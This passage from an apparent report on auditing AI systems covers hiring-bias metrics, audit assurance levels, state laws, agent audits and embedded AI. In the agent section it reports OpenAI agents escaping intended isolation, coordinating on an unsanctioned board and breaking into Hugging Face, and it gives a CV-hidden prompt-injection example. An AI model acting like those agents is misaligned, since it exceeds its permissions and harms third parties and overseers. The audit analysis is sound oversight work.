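In three of the four combinations, the ratio was below 0.8 at the real cut-off but not at the median, so the median metric missed it. The gap was substantial for people of two or more ethnicities, whose ratio was 0.85 at the median and 0.75 at the real cut-off in one model, and 0.88 and 0.78 in another. It was trivial for Black candidates, at 0.800 and 0.786. The fourth error went the other way, with a ratio for Asian candidates of 0.799 at the median but 0.91 at the real cut-off. The metric thus worked tolerably well for a company whose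 cut-off was in the middle of the scale, but an employer that interviews the top 3% has less reason to trust it.

Filippi and colleagues propose two alternatives. One averages the impact ratio over all possible cut-offs, and the other gives the share of cut-offs at which the ratio is at least 0.8. But they concede that if the employer's cut-off is known, ordinary selection rates calculated at that point are better. Auditors can calculate these under the present law because its metrics are only a minimum, though they may have to look for the cut-off. Lam and colleagues describe a tool that displays candidates in pages. Candidates on the first page are much more likely to hear from a recruiter, so the end of that page acts as a cut-off even though nobody chose it.

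The city appears not to have changed the metric. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, the official page for the rule, lists only the text that took effect in July 2023. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's November briefing on the department, lists junk fees and chatbots as the subjects of the department's proposed rules. The department almost certainly knew about the problem, because Holistic AI warned it in January 2023, before it adopted the rule, that some distributions of scores could make the metric misleading.

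### Missing, pooled and synthetic data

Many applicants do not state their sex or race. In the pymetrics data, race is missing for 60% of applicants and gender for 52%. DCWP does not let auditors infer these details, for example from names, so auditors have to leave these applicants out of the ratios and report how many they left out.

This avoids wrong guesses, but the ratios then describe only the people who answered. Suppose that in the first example another 100 women applied without stating their sex, and the tool selected 40 of them. Its true selection rate for women would be 106 in 400, or 26.5%, and their ratio would be 0.88 instead of 0.73. If the tool had selected none of the 100, the ratio would have been 0.55. Readers can see from the published number of unknowns that the ratio may be wrong, but not whether it is too high or too low.

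An employer can also rely on an audit that pools data from several companies, if the employer has contributed its own records or has never used the tool. The companies need not have hired for similar jobs. Even an employer with three years of adequate data may choose the pooled audit over one based on its own applicants.

Bommasani and colleagues found a clear case of pooled results hiding adverse impact. Across all applications, the pymetrics models recommended 58.3% of white and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. The vendor's own researchers had earlier published similarly reassuring figures. Bommasani and colleagues then examined each position separately, as is done under US guidelines on discrimination. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 17.6% showed adverse impact against them, or 10.6% after correcting for the number of tests. About a quarter of all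 applications from Black applicants went to positions with adverse impact.

Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, quotes Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, who explains that this can happen because a model might favour a group for warehouse jobs and disfavour it for finance jobs. Suppose a model selects 60 of 100 Black applicants and 40 of 100 white applicants for warehouse jobs, but 20 of 100 Black applicants and 40 of 100 white applicants for finance jobs. It selects 80 of 200 applicants from each group overall, so the pooled ratio is 1.0. For finance jobs alone, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.5.

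In this case, the pooled ratio also averages over many models, because the vendor trained its models for particular clients and roles, and it may not describe any of them. But fewer than half of the 1,746 positions had enough data for the analysis of Black applicants, so auditing each position separately would often leave groups too small to analyze. An auditor could report both pooled and per-position ratios and, where a position has too few applicants, combine only similar jobs that use the same model.

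If there isn't enough historical data for what the rule calls a "statistically significant" audit, auditors may use test data, which can include made-up applicants. DCWP has set no requirements for test data, and Cen and Alur warn that different ways of constructing it can lead to very different results. An auditor could give fictional men and women identical qualifications, to see whether sex, or something closely tied to it, affects the tool's results. Another auditor could copy the differences found among real applicants, to see whom the tool would probably select. The same tool might have a ratio of 1.0 in the first test and 0.7 in the second, even if neither auditor made a mistake.

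DCWP has not defined statistical significance for these audits either. The phrase is odd because significance normally describes a difference between groups, and a fair tool may show no significant difference however much data there is. The department presumably means enough data to detect a difference if one exists.

Cen and Alur suggest treating an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the starting assumption works like a legal presumption. With 3 selections out of 12, an auditor could not rebut either a presumption that the tool is fair or a presumption that it is biased. Somebody has to decide who bears the burden of proof, which the city's rule does not specify.

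The age and origin of the records matter too. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino suspect that some published audits used data that did not come from New York, based on the population figures in those audits. They would restrict audits to data from the last 12 months and from hiring relevant to the city. The data would then match current applicants more closely, but auditors would have fewer records. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino also want regulators to re-examine a few randomly chosen audited systems in full, because auditors depend on data that companies hand over.

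### Whether the score predicts anything

An employer can calculate an impact ratio as soon as it has selected people, without waiting to learn who would have been good at the job. The ratio therefore doesn't measure whether the tool works. A program that picked applicants at random would have ratios close to 1.0 in any large sample, which is better than many carefully designed tests achieve.

Local Law 144 also does not require a separate check of whether scores predict job performance. Bommasani and colleagues did not measure this either, but their account of how pymetrics trained its models gives some reason to want one. The vendor used at least 50 of a client's current employees in a role as positive examples and random profiles from its database as negative ones. A high score therefore means that a candidate plays the games as those employees do. Unless the client chose only its best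 staff, the model may have learned to recognise typical employees instead of good ones.

To check a hiring model's predictions, an auditor needs to know how applicants performed on the job, but the employer only knows this about the people it hired. The pymetrics models did not recommend 41.8% of applications. Bommasani and colleagues treat these as rejections because positions received an average of 2,404 applications, too many for managers to read.

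If an employer hires the 100 applicants out of 1,000 who score highest on a screening tool, and 80 of them do well, an auditor can report that 80% of hires succeeded. But if 50 of the 900 rejected applicants would also have done well, the tool found 62% of the good candidates, and if 600 would have, it found only 12%. Without data on how rejected applicants would have performed, the auditor cannot tell which figure is closer to the truth. Nor can the auditor tell whether the tool misses a larger share of the good candidates among women than among men, a common measure of fairness known as equality of opportunity.

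Lenders have the same difficulty, because they never learn whether the people they refused would have repaid. An auditor can, however, check every flood forecast, because the forecast does not affect whether the river rises. Hospital readmission models fall in between. The hospital can see which patients return, but if staff give extra care to those the model flags, a correct warning may look like a false alarm.

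An employer could fill the gap by hiring a few low scorers at random, though not many would agree to this. It could also study the low scorers managers chose anyway. According to earlier research that Bommasani and colleagues cite, managers shortlist 18% to 31% of applicants ranked in the bottom half when they have fewer applications to read. But managers choose these people for a reason, so their performance is a poor guide to how the rest would have performed.

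The required metrics have other blind spots:

- **Later decisions.** A tool's ratio may be 1.0 while interviewers turn down most of the women it recommends. Cen and Alur note that the city has not specified whether an audit should cover the tool alone or the whole process around it.
- **Other kinds of discrimination.** The metrics cover only sex, race and ethnicity. In a lawsuit over the screening software of Workday, a large vendor, the job seeker Derek Mobley alleges discrimination by age and disability as well as race, as Dunham reports.
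- **Repeated rejection.** Of the pymetrics applicants who applied to ten positions, 4% received no recommendation from any of them, which is more than one would expect by chance. This could happen even if every employer had perfect ratios, and no employer could detect it from its own records.

A group ratio also cannot identify which applicants a biased tool has harmed. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) proposes checking decisions one at a time. The method replaces a candidate's sex, race and closely related details with those of the advantaged group, scores the candidate again and flags the decision if it changes.

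Barach tried this on census data, using high income to represent a successful application. Reviewers who looked at the 5% of decisions with the largest changes in score would have found 55% of the harmed candidates, compared with 6% if they had selected cases by group. The method was bound to do well on this measure, because Barach defines a harmed candidate as one whose rejection the same substitution reverses. It also misses any stand-in for race or sex that the auditor has not listed. That would be a serious weakness with pymetrics, whose games have no obvious connection with race but whose models still had an adverse impact.

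### A language model that writes summaries

Whether Local Law 144 covers a language model that summarises candidates for recruiters depends mainly on what the model writes.

DCWP's rule does not mention summaries. It excludes tools that translate or transcribe existing text, but a summary goes further than a transcript because the model selects what to leave out. However, the rule covers only predictions and classifications. A language model predicts the next word, but the rule describes a prediction as an expected outcome, such as a candidate's likelihood of success, so next-word prediction probably does not bring summaries under the rule.

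| What the model writes | Is it simplified output? |
|---|---|
| "Six years in sales, managed a team of four" | Probably not, since it only restates facts |
| "Strong leadership skills" | Arguably, since the rule's examples include assigning a skill or trait to a candidate |
| "Recommend for interview" | Yes, since the rule lists recommendations |

The law applies to a recommendation only if the employer gives it enough weight. For summaries, the weight makes no difference, so a recruiter could read nothing else and still not need a bias audit. A court might read the law more broadly than the department has, because the law introduces its list of outputs with "including".

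Even if the law covered the summaries, an auditor would need something to count. The auditor could easily count recommendations, or calculate how often the model attributes leadership skills to men and to women. With a purely factual summary, the auditor could only count whom the recruiter selects after reading it, which mixes the effect of the summary with the recruiter's own judgement. Suppose the model leaves out management experience more often for women than for men. The women's selection rate might fall, but the required figures would not show that the summaries were the cause. To find the omissions, the auditor would have to compare the summaries with the original interviews.

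## Generative models, general-purpose models and agents

An auditor might take half an hour to check one summary against its interview, and the next summary will be a different text. An auditor of credit scores can describe every possible output, because each is a number between two limits. A language model that chooses from 50,000 words and word fragments could in principle write about 10⁹⁴ different texts just twenty words or fragments long. Nearly all of them would be gibberish, but the rest would still be too many to list. Unlike the pymetrics models, most language models also choose their words partly at random, so an auditor may have to run the same prompt several times.

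There is also no single correct output to compare against. Two good recruiters would summarise the same interview differently, and both summaries could be fine. An auditor can check narrower questions, such as whether every statement in the summary appears in the transcript, but has to decide which of them matter for the particular use.

A general-purpose model may have no single use. Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar (2024), in *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI*, conclude that nobody can write standards covering even most of the harms such systems might cause. They therefore propose open-ended risk audits for the provider and the model, and compliance audits, which need fixed benchmarks, only for individual applications.

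The same model can also behave differently in two products. Brundage and colleagues list settings that affect its behaviour, including the developer's standing instructions (the "system prompt"), filters on inputs and outputs, and the databases it can search. If somebody loosens a filter after a test, the result may no longer hold, even though the model is the same. The Center for Democracy and Technology (2025), a US non-profit that works on digital rights, advises auditors to disclose their methods, their assumptions and the version they examined. For a generative system, the version needs to cover these settings as well as the model.

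### What a clean test can establish

Auditors who cannot check every output have to check a sample. Suppose an auditor sends a medical chatbot 3,000 prompts and finds no dangerous answers. If the true failure rate is p and the prompts are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The auditor wants to know how high p could be without making a clean result implausible. At 95% confidence, the limit is the value of p that gives a clean result only 5% of the time:

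(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ 3,000 = 0.1%

The 3 in the numerator comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The upper limit for any large clean sample is therefore about 3 divided by the number of prompts.

If people use the chatbot ten million times a day, a failure rate of 0.1% means 10,000 dangerous answers a day. The true number may be much lower, or even zero, but this test cannot rule out 10,000. To lower that upper limit to one a day, the auditor would need to run about 30 million prompts with no dangerous answers.

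Even the 0.1% limit holds only if the test prompts resemble real use. Suppose 1% of real questions are in Welsh, the chatbot fails on a fifth of those, and the test includes no Welsh questions. That would produce 20,000 failures a day, twice the supposed maximum. The prompts must also be independent. If the auditor wrote 30 questions and reworded each one 100 times, and all versions of a question succeed or fail together, the real sample size is 30 and the limit is about 10%. If whoever marks the answers misses half of the failures, the original limit doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%.

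This kind of calculation is of little use for assessing the risk of deliberate misuse, because attackers keep trying prompts until one works rather than choosing them at random. Auditors therefore also use red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke failures. Red-teaming can prove that a failure is possible but cannot measure the failure rate, because the number of failures found depends on the testers' skill and patience.

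### Eight language models as recruiters

A language model is much easier to audit when it has one fixed task. For *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues obtained 1,373 applications for teaching jobs from a large Texas school district through a public records request. They used the 801 that included both a résumé and a video interview. As far as they knew, the district did not use algorithms to evaluate applicants, so they built a simple screening tool. A language model received the job requirements, the résumé and a transcript of the interview, then summarised the candidate's qualifications and gave a hiring recommendation from 1 ("definitely do not hire") to 5 ("definitely hire").

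They first calculated impact ratios, as Local Law 144 requires, for OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The results depended on which scores counted as selection. If only a 5 counted, women did better than men, and Black and Hispanic applicants did better than white ones, although these estimates were imprecise. If a 4 was enough, white applicants did better and the sexes were nearly equal. If a 3 was enough, all the groups were nearly equal. Even precise ratios would not have shown whether the model was biased or the groups differed in their qualifications.

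To separate these explanations, Gaebler and colleagues used the same method as the 2004 résumé study. They made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four races and two genders, for a total of 6,408. They changed the name, title and pronouns to suggest each race and gender, and chose the college at random from three similar Texas universities. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral rated the applications. The models generally gave moderately higher ratings to women than to men, and to Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates than to white ones. The racial gaps were smaller for Mistral's models.

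The team then tested whether GPT-3.5's results depended on the prompt. They reworded it four times by having another model translate it into a foreign language and back. In other runs, they left out the summary, left out the interview, told the model to follow federal anti-discrimination guidance, or replaced the district with a mostly white one in West Virginia. The gaps varied modestly in size, but the general pattern persisted.

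This is good evidence that auditors can test a language model for bias in a bounded use. They don't need to know the right rating for an application, because two applications that differ only in signs of race or gender should get the same rating. But the result does not transfer easily. Gaebler and colleagues tested models from early 2024 or before, and they cite other studies that found gaps in the opposite direction. An auditor of a current hiring tool would have to repeat the experiment on that tool.

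Like Barach's substitutions, the method can miss proxies for race and gender. Race and gender were still fairly easy to predict from the applications after the researchers removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs.

The main analysis covers only the ratings. The same pairs of applications could also show whether a model omits more from women's summaries than from men's, separately from any effect of the recruiter's judgement.

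### Audits at three levels

For models with many uses, Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar propose that independent third parties separately audit the provider, the model and the applications built on it.

| Level | What the auditor examines | Access | What the audit can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | The provider's procedures, development records and division of responsibilities | Highest, including staff and internal documents | Whether the provider manages foreseeable risks, and who is responsible for them |
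| Model | Performance, response to unusual inputs, and how easily an attacker can extract training data | Medium, including the model and its training data | Capabilities and limitations that are likely to carry over to applications |
| Application | A product's purpose and its effects on people | Lowest, often the same as a customer's | Legal compliance, and harms that depend on context, such as discrimination |

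Each audit supplies information to the others. Governance auditors get the provider to specify the model's intended uses, so application auditors can check whether a product fits them. Model auditors report limitations, and application auditors check whether the product's developer has allowed for them. For example, if a model audit finds that summaries of interviews longer than an hour tend to lose details, the auditor of a hiring product knows to test long interviews. If the product's logs later show that the model also garbles the answers of candidates who stammer, this should be reported to the provider, and governance auditors should check that the provider has a procedure for acting on such reports.

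Mökander and colleagues argue that auditing applications is not enough, even if that is where harm occurs, because some risks, such as those from the choice of training data, are best dealt with earlier. It would also be wasteful for the auditors of a thousand products built on one model to search separately for the same flaw in it.

A more serious objection is that audits at different levels can all miss the same harm. Suppose the model auditor reports the lost details as a minor limitation. A developer then adds a feature that ranks candidates by how much relevant experience their summaries mention, and the application auditor tests it on half-hour interviews. An employer that holds two-hour interviews may rank its most experienced candidates too low, even if both auditors accurately described what they tested.

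Mökander and colleagues accept that the levels overlap and say the audits must be coordinated, but they leave the institutions needed for coordination to later work. They would also use application audits selectively, and they decided against governance audits for companies that build applications on someone else's model. The developer in this example might therefore face no audit.

They also acknowledge that auditors have no agreed way to measure concepts such as robustness, and that companies can tune their models to any measure that becomes standard. It is unclear, for example, what a robustness score of 7 out of 10 would mean. They add that model audits cannot cover some harms, such as job losses among translators.

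### Why the company becomes the object

Brundage and colleagues are concerned with "frontier" systems, the general-purpose systems that are no more than a year behind the state of the art. They want auditors to assess the whole company, because an auditor can be right about one system and still give a misleading picture of the risks. They describe four ways in which this can happen:

- The auditor examines the flagship product, while a riskier internal model has fewer safeguards.
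- The company changes the settings after the audit, or the audited settings never matched those of the real product.
- Parts that are safe separately become unsafe in combination, as in the hiring example.
- The company protects its public product well but not its model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A thief could run the model without any of the company's safeguards.

Auditors would therefore also examine how the company makes decisions and how it uses its computing hardware. Unexplained chip use, for instance, might reveal an undisclosed training run.

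Few auditors could do all this at once, so Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels.

| Level | Main access | Duration | What the auditor can conclude | What the auditor can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Use of several versions of one system, plus a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months | There were no glaring problems in that system | Gaps between documents and practice; any concealment |
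| 2. Moderate | Some access to the inner workings of key systems; logs, decision records and staff interviews | Months or longer | The company followed its procedures in the areas examined | Problems elsewhere; sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring and authority to examine anything | Several years | The findings about the company are very likely true | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
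| 4. Very high | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Continuous | The company is complying, even if it has strong reasons to cheat | Completely new methods of evasion |

They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they considered level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for level 1, $1 million or more for level 2, and several million dollars a year for levels 3 and 4.

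Brundage and colleagues' sample conclusion for level 1 is that, in three weeks of testing, "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". As with the clean sample of 3,000 prompts, how reassuring this is depends on how thorough the search was. They concede that some standards in other fields would not count level 1 as an audit.

The levels are useful mainly because they require auditors to state what they could have missed. They are still a proposal, and only a record of many audits could show that higher levels predict fewer failures. Several people who wrote the proposal work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, which could gain work if companies adopted the levels.

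### State laws on frontier audits

In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The duty applies to developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the preceding year, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains. They will need annual audits from 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of the act takes effect. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In most other respects, the act closely follows laws in California and New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

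The Illinois audit is a compliance audit. According to LegiScan's summary, *IL SB0315* (2026), the act requires each large developer to write, publish and follow its own framework for catastrophic risks. The auditor will therefore probably check, in part, whether the company has kept its own promises, as in an ISO/IEC 42001 audit.

California has concentrated on the auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills in September 2026, CIO Dive reported. According to Senator Jerry McNerney's office, SB 813 sets up a voluntary framework for "independent verification organizations", which will assess AI models and systems. The state must start certifying these organizations by January 2028, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026). AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit, according to the Transparency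 Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Virginia has only told a legislative commission to recommend a licensing scheme.

A bipartisan draft bill from two House members would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws that target the development of AI models, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. If a similar bill passed in 2027, it could suspend the Illinois audit duty before the first audit was due.

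The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could overlook the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect companies more than the public. Its example is New York City's hiring law, which seems to have been too narrow to change what employers do. Gaebler and colleagues cite a count of only 19 published audits in the law's first six months. The Illinois act emphasizes catastrophic risks, so it may leave out everyday harms to ordinary users, such as biased summaries.

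The organisation's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that assessors still struggle to build tests that measure what they intend, that it is hard to predict how people will use a system, and that experts disagree about the main risks. Lawmakers can require auditors to report these problems, though they cannot solve them by requiring more audits.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out that many assessors are small and depend on money from the companies they assess. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* objects that AI companies' safety claims still rest on tests by the companies themselves or by assessors they have chosen.

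A recent case shows how hard this dependence is to avoid. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a non-profit, investigated, and Stan reports that its inquiry used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, as much as Brundage and colleagues expect an entire level 1 audit to cost. METR also relied on a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack, which might share some of that model's blind spots. METR's findings were unflattering to OpenAI despite the credits, but an assessor that needs such help cannot easily investigate a company that refuses to give it.

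### What belongs in an audit of an agent

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools and taking actions. Suppose an employer replaces its interview summariser with an agent that reads applications, looks candidates up online, books interviews and sends rejections. The underlying model may be the same, but an audit of the model would now miss much of what can go wrong.

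An agent's **tools** determine how far the effects of a mistake can reach. When the summariser misjudged a candidate, a recruiter could still notice the error. If the agent can send email, it may send the candidate a rejection before anyone has checked its assessment.

**Permissions** limit the damage an agent can do. If the agent can read the whole personnel mailbox, an applicant could hide an instruction in a CV to forward other people's applications. If the agent can open only one application at a time, the same instruction would do much less harm.

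**Memory** can change the agent's behaviour without a model update. After seeing a few weak candidates from one college, the agent might store a note that the college is poor and apply it to every later candidate from there. An auditor who starts every test with an empty memory would miss this.

**Other agents** can get round a limit that applies to only one agent. The employer may forbid its agent to look up candidates' ages, but a background-check company's agent might supply them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of the OpenAI agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Testing one agent by itself could not have revealed this coordination.

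An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 50-step task without a mistake only about 60% of the time, if its errors are independent and it never corrects them. Auditors therefore have to sample whole runs, which cost more than single prompts. Because they cannot send 3,000 real rejections, they also need a mock mailbox and calendar, and the agent may behave differently with these than with real ones.

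Including all of this makes the audit expensive, and each new tool may put the audit's conclusions out of date. But an agent's permissions are easier to audit than its behaviour. An auditor can list the folders the agent can open and the actions that need a person's approval, then try to break each limit, but can't list everything the agent might write. If the software prevents the agent from sending any rejection without a recruiter's approval, this protection should still work after a change of model. The auditor still has to check whether recruiters read the rejections before approving them.

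### Thirteen frameworks on a ladder

Most audit frameworks predate the widespread use of agents. In *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026) asked whether such frameworks are still fit for purpose. From 19,069 unique records, they read 124 articles in full and kept 13 frameworks published between 2020 and 2024, including NIST's and the one by Lam and colleagues. Most of the articles they rejected after a full reading were about using AI to conduct audits.

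Lupo and colleagues rated each framework from 0 to 5 on governance, operations and audit. At level 1, evidence consists of documents and checklists. At level 4, which they call "posture-ready", software continuously collects evidence and compares it with set thresholds. A high rating in one area could not offset a low one in another, and no framework reached level 4 in all three.

The frameworks fell into three groups:

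- Some had clear audit procedures but relied on documents and manual reports. One example is capAI, a procedure for assessing conformity with the EU AI Act.
- NIST's framework and the EU's self-assessment list for trustworthy AI were stronger on governance but scored 0 on audit, because they do not specify how to turn measurements into an audit conclusion.
- A few technical proposals could collect evidence continuously, for example in a blockchain ledger, but generally scored 0 on governance because they do not define acceptable performance.

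The review's ladder measures a framework's readiness for continuous, automated assurance, because Lupo and colleagues believe that people reading documents cannot keep up with agents that may exist for only seconds. A low score therefore does not show that a framework is unsuited to agents. Such short lives are a real problem for anyone who wants to check every run, but an auditor can still examine the template from which a company creates its agents, the permissions they all receive and a sample of their logs. A framework that did this well by hand would score poorly on the ladder, even though one that automatically monitored the wrong things could score well.

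Lupo and colleagues then present their own framework and rate it at level 4 on the ladder they designed. They illustrate it by applying one of the Australian government's AI guardrails to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. The example shows how one might use the framework, but an independent team would have to test it before its rating could be compared with the other 13. The framework also reduces the evidence for each claim to a pass or a fail, so a reader who sees only the result could not tell a narrow pass from a comfortable one.

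### A drug maker that relied on AI agents

Regulators can sometimes deal with agents under rules that were not written for AI. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspected a homeopathic drug maker in October 2025 and sent it a warning letter in April 2026. According to the letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), the company had told investigators that it used AI agents to help it comply with FDA regulations. The agents had created product specifications, procedures and master production or control records.

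The company's violation was failing to review the documents and make sure they were accurate and met manufacturing rules. The FDA did not object to this use of AI. If the company resumes production and uses AI for such work, an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear whatever the agents produce.

The inspectors also found that the company had distributed drugs without first validating its manufacturing process, which the law requires. The company said it did not know of this requirement because the AI agent had never mentioned it. A careful review of everything the agent wrote might not have revealed the omission, because the reviewer would have had to start from the regulations and look for what was missing, as the inspectors did.

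The letter is weak evidence that AI caused the company's problems. Investigators also found insects and filth in the facility, and the company had released products without testing them for microbes. A company this careless might well have skipped validation even if it had not used an agent. The FDA also did not report testing the agent. Its inspectors examined the factory, the records and the people responsible for them. This was enough to establish the violations, but not to determine whether the same agent is giving other drug makers the same incomplete advice.

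## AI embedded in products and larger systems

When AI works inside a machine, auditors are more likely to test the AI component carefully and the rest of the machine too little, which is the opposite of the mistake the FDA's inspectors made.

Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Flight-control software pushed the nose down whenever a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitching up too steeply. In both accidents the sensor was wrong, and the software did what its designers had specified. In their review of AI audits, Davis and colleagues attribute the crashes largely to two failures of integration, meaning how parts, and the people responsible for them, work together. Boeing changed how the software worked within the aircraft without adequate review, and pilots had no training in countering its errors.

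The software was not AI, and the aviation industry already required audits of integration. Such accidents are rare in aviation, so the audits probably help. But the two crashes show that auditors can examine a whole system and still miss a serious problem.

### How a sound component can fail in a machine

Suppose a packing robot works next to people. An AI camera detects anyone who comes within a metre of the robot's arm, and a controller then stops the arm. An auditor confirms that the camera detects people reliably within 0.1 seconds, as its supplier promises. The controller needs another 0.2 seconds to pass on the signal, and the arm needs 0.3 seconds to stop. In that time, someone walking at 1.6 metres a second covers

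1.6 × (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3) = 0.96 metres

so the arm stops with 4 centimetres to spare. If the factory then moves the signal to a busier network, which adds 0.15 seconds, the person covers 1.2 metres and reaches the arm while it is still moving. The camera, the controller and the brakes would all still pass their own audits.

Interfaces between parts can fail even when the timing is right. The camera might report how many people it can see, which would be zero when dirt covers the lens, and the controller would treat this as an empty floor. Each design team may have assumed that the other would deal with dirty lenses.

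The machine also needs a fallback for when the camera stops responding. The controller could stop the arm or continue with the last reading. Stopping is safer, but if the connection drops ten times a shift, workers with targets to meet may find a way to bypass the camera.

Workers' expectations can be a hazard too. After the robot arm has stopped for them a few hundred times, some will start reaching past it without switching it off. A more reliable camera may even encourage this. An auditor is unlikely to discover the habit without watching people use the robot.

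Davis and colleagues list four common integration faults from an aerospace case study: parts that act in the wrong sequence, safety margins that shrink when someone adds or removes a part, failures to alert the right people, and unexpected outputs from unfamiliar inputs. To catch such faults, aerospace certification requires auditors to be independent outsiders, follow a traceable procedure based on a standard, and test evidence at the same level as the requirement. For the packing robot, the last condition would mean moving a dummy towards the arm at walking speed, on the factory's own network, with the lens both clean and dirty.

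### Fifty-eight audits of how systems fit together

Davis and colleagues wanted to know how far AI audits do anything similar. They searched six databases in November 2024 and added 77 documents from their own collection, which gave them the 4,259 documents they screened. The 58 they kept all concerned audits that looked beyond the model. These audits examined three kinds of connection, and a single audit could cover more than one:

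| Connection | Example from Davis and colleagues | Who is usually involved |
|---|---|---|
| Between components of one system | Does sending patients' records to a diagnostic model introduce formatting errors that change its output? | Developers |
| Between a system and its environment | How do doctors use a diagnostic system's recommendations when they decide whom to treat first? | Domain experts and end users |
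| Between systems | How do a language model's summaries of patients' records affect a second model that predicts clinical risk? | Managers and policymakers |

All three examples come from healthcare, as do 20 of the 58 documents. Only six documents (10.3%) cover embodied devices, such as internet-connected sensors, and four (6.9%) cover robots. The maker of a packing robot would therefore find few precedents. Most of the 58 documents (65.5%) are untried proposals.

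Even audits selected for looking beyond the model often measured little besides the model. One claimed to audit systems that classify melanomas but reported only measures of the model, such as its sensitivity. Six documents assessed whether the connections between parts were compatible, and four assessed whether somebody had clear authority over decisions. Fewer than 5% referred to an established standard, and nearly three-quarters took an internal approach. As a group, the documents met only the third aerospace condition, which Davis and colleagues had used to select them. The researchers conclude that this work resembles evaluation more than formal auditing.

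Connections between separate AI systems received the weakest coverage. Auditors usually assessed the supplier's model and the customer's application separately, and the supplier and customer rarely worked together to trace faults from one system to the other. A summariser and a hospital's risk model could both pass their audits without anyone testing the risk model on the summaries it receives, as with the hiring product built on a summariser.

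The review's searches ended in 2024, so it cannot show how people audit embedded AI now. Seventeen of the 58 documents appeared in 2024, more than in any earlier year, so later work may well have filled some of the gaps. Davis and colleagues also searched mainly academic sources in English and left out standards from ISO and the engineering body IEEE. Machine makers are more likely to record their safety methods in standards and internal files than in journals, so the four documents on robots probably understate the safety work done in factories. A count of publications also cannot show how often people carry out these audits or whether the audits prevent accidents.

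### Suppliers and closed components

The packing robot's camera probably comes from another company, and the robot's maker may never have seen the images used to train the camera's software. Mökander and Floridi (2022) observed the drug company AstraZeneca for 12 months and describe how the same problem arose there in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*.

In late 2021, an outside firm audited how closely AstraZeneca followed the data and AI ethics principles it had published a year earlier. The auditors reviewed the company's governance and examined some projects in depth. They relied on interviews and sample documents and did not test any AI systems. The company had no complete inventory of its AI, so the auditors depended on its business units to suggest projects.

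One of the principles calls for robust and inclusive datasets, so the auditors asked how teams had collected, cleaned and processed their training data. This worked for systems that AstraZeneca had trained itself. When a system came from an outside partner, neither the company nor the auditors had a full view of the partner's data or procedures. "I don't know to be honest. We don't have access to that data," said one employee, who had tried unsuccessfully to get the data for a particular system.

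Mökander and Floridi recommend applying the same requirements to bought systems as to those built in-house, because teams might otherwise outsource their most sensitive projects. They would add ethical criteria to the company's existing purchasing process. This makes sense because a buyer has the most leverage before signing the contract, but it does little for systems the company already uses. AstraZeneca, with an annual turnover of $26 billion, could not get the data, so a small maker of packing robots may struggle to get it even before signing.

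The study covers only one company, AstraZeneca, which also funded Mökander's doctorate. But the company had no obvious reason to exaggerate how little it knew about its partners' data.

EU law gives some makers more leverage. Article 25 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, added fines for breaching this duty.

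### What an auditor can conclude about a closed component

An auditor who cannot look inside the camera can still unplug it, cover the lens, delay its signal or replace its output with a wrong one, and see whether the arm stops. If a separate laser scanner stops the arm every time, the auditor can conclude that the machine tolerates these failures, without knowing what might cause them.

The auditor should also check whether the two safeguards can fail together. Suppose the camera and the scanner each miss one approaching person in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both will miss the same person only once in a million approaches. But if steam from a nearby machine blinds both in one approach out of 10,000, the combined failure rate is at least 1 in 10,000, a hundred times higher. The camera's supplier could not have found this in its own laboratory, but an auditor could find it by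 testing the robot next to the steam, without access to the camera's code or data.

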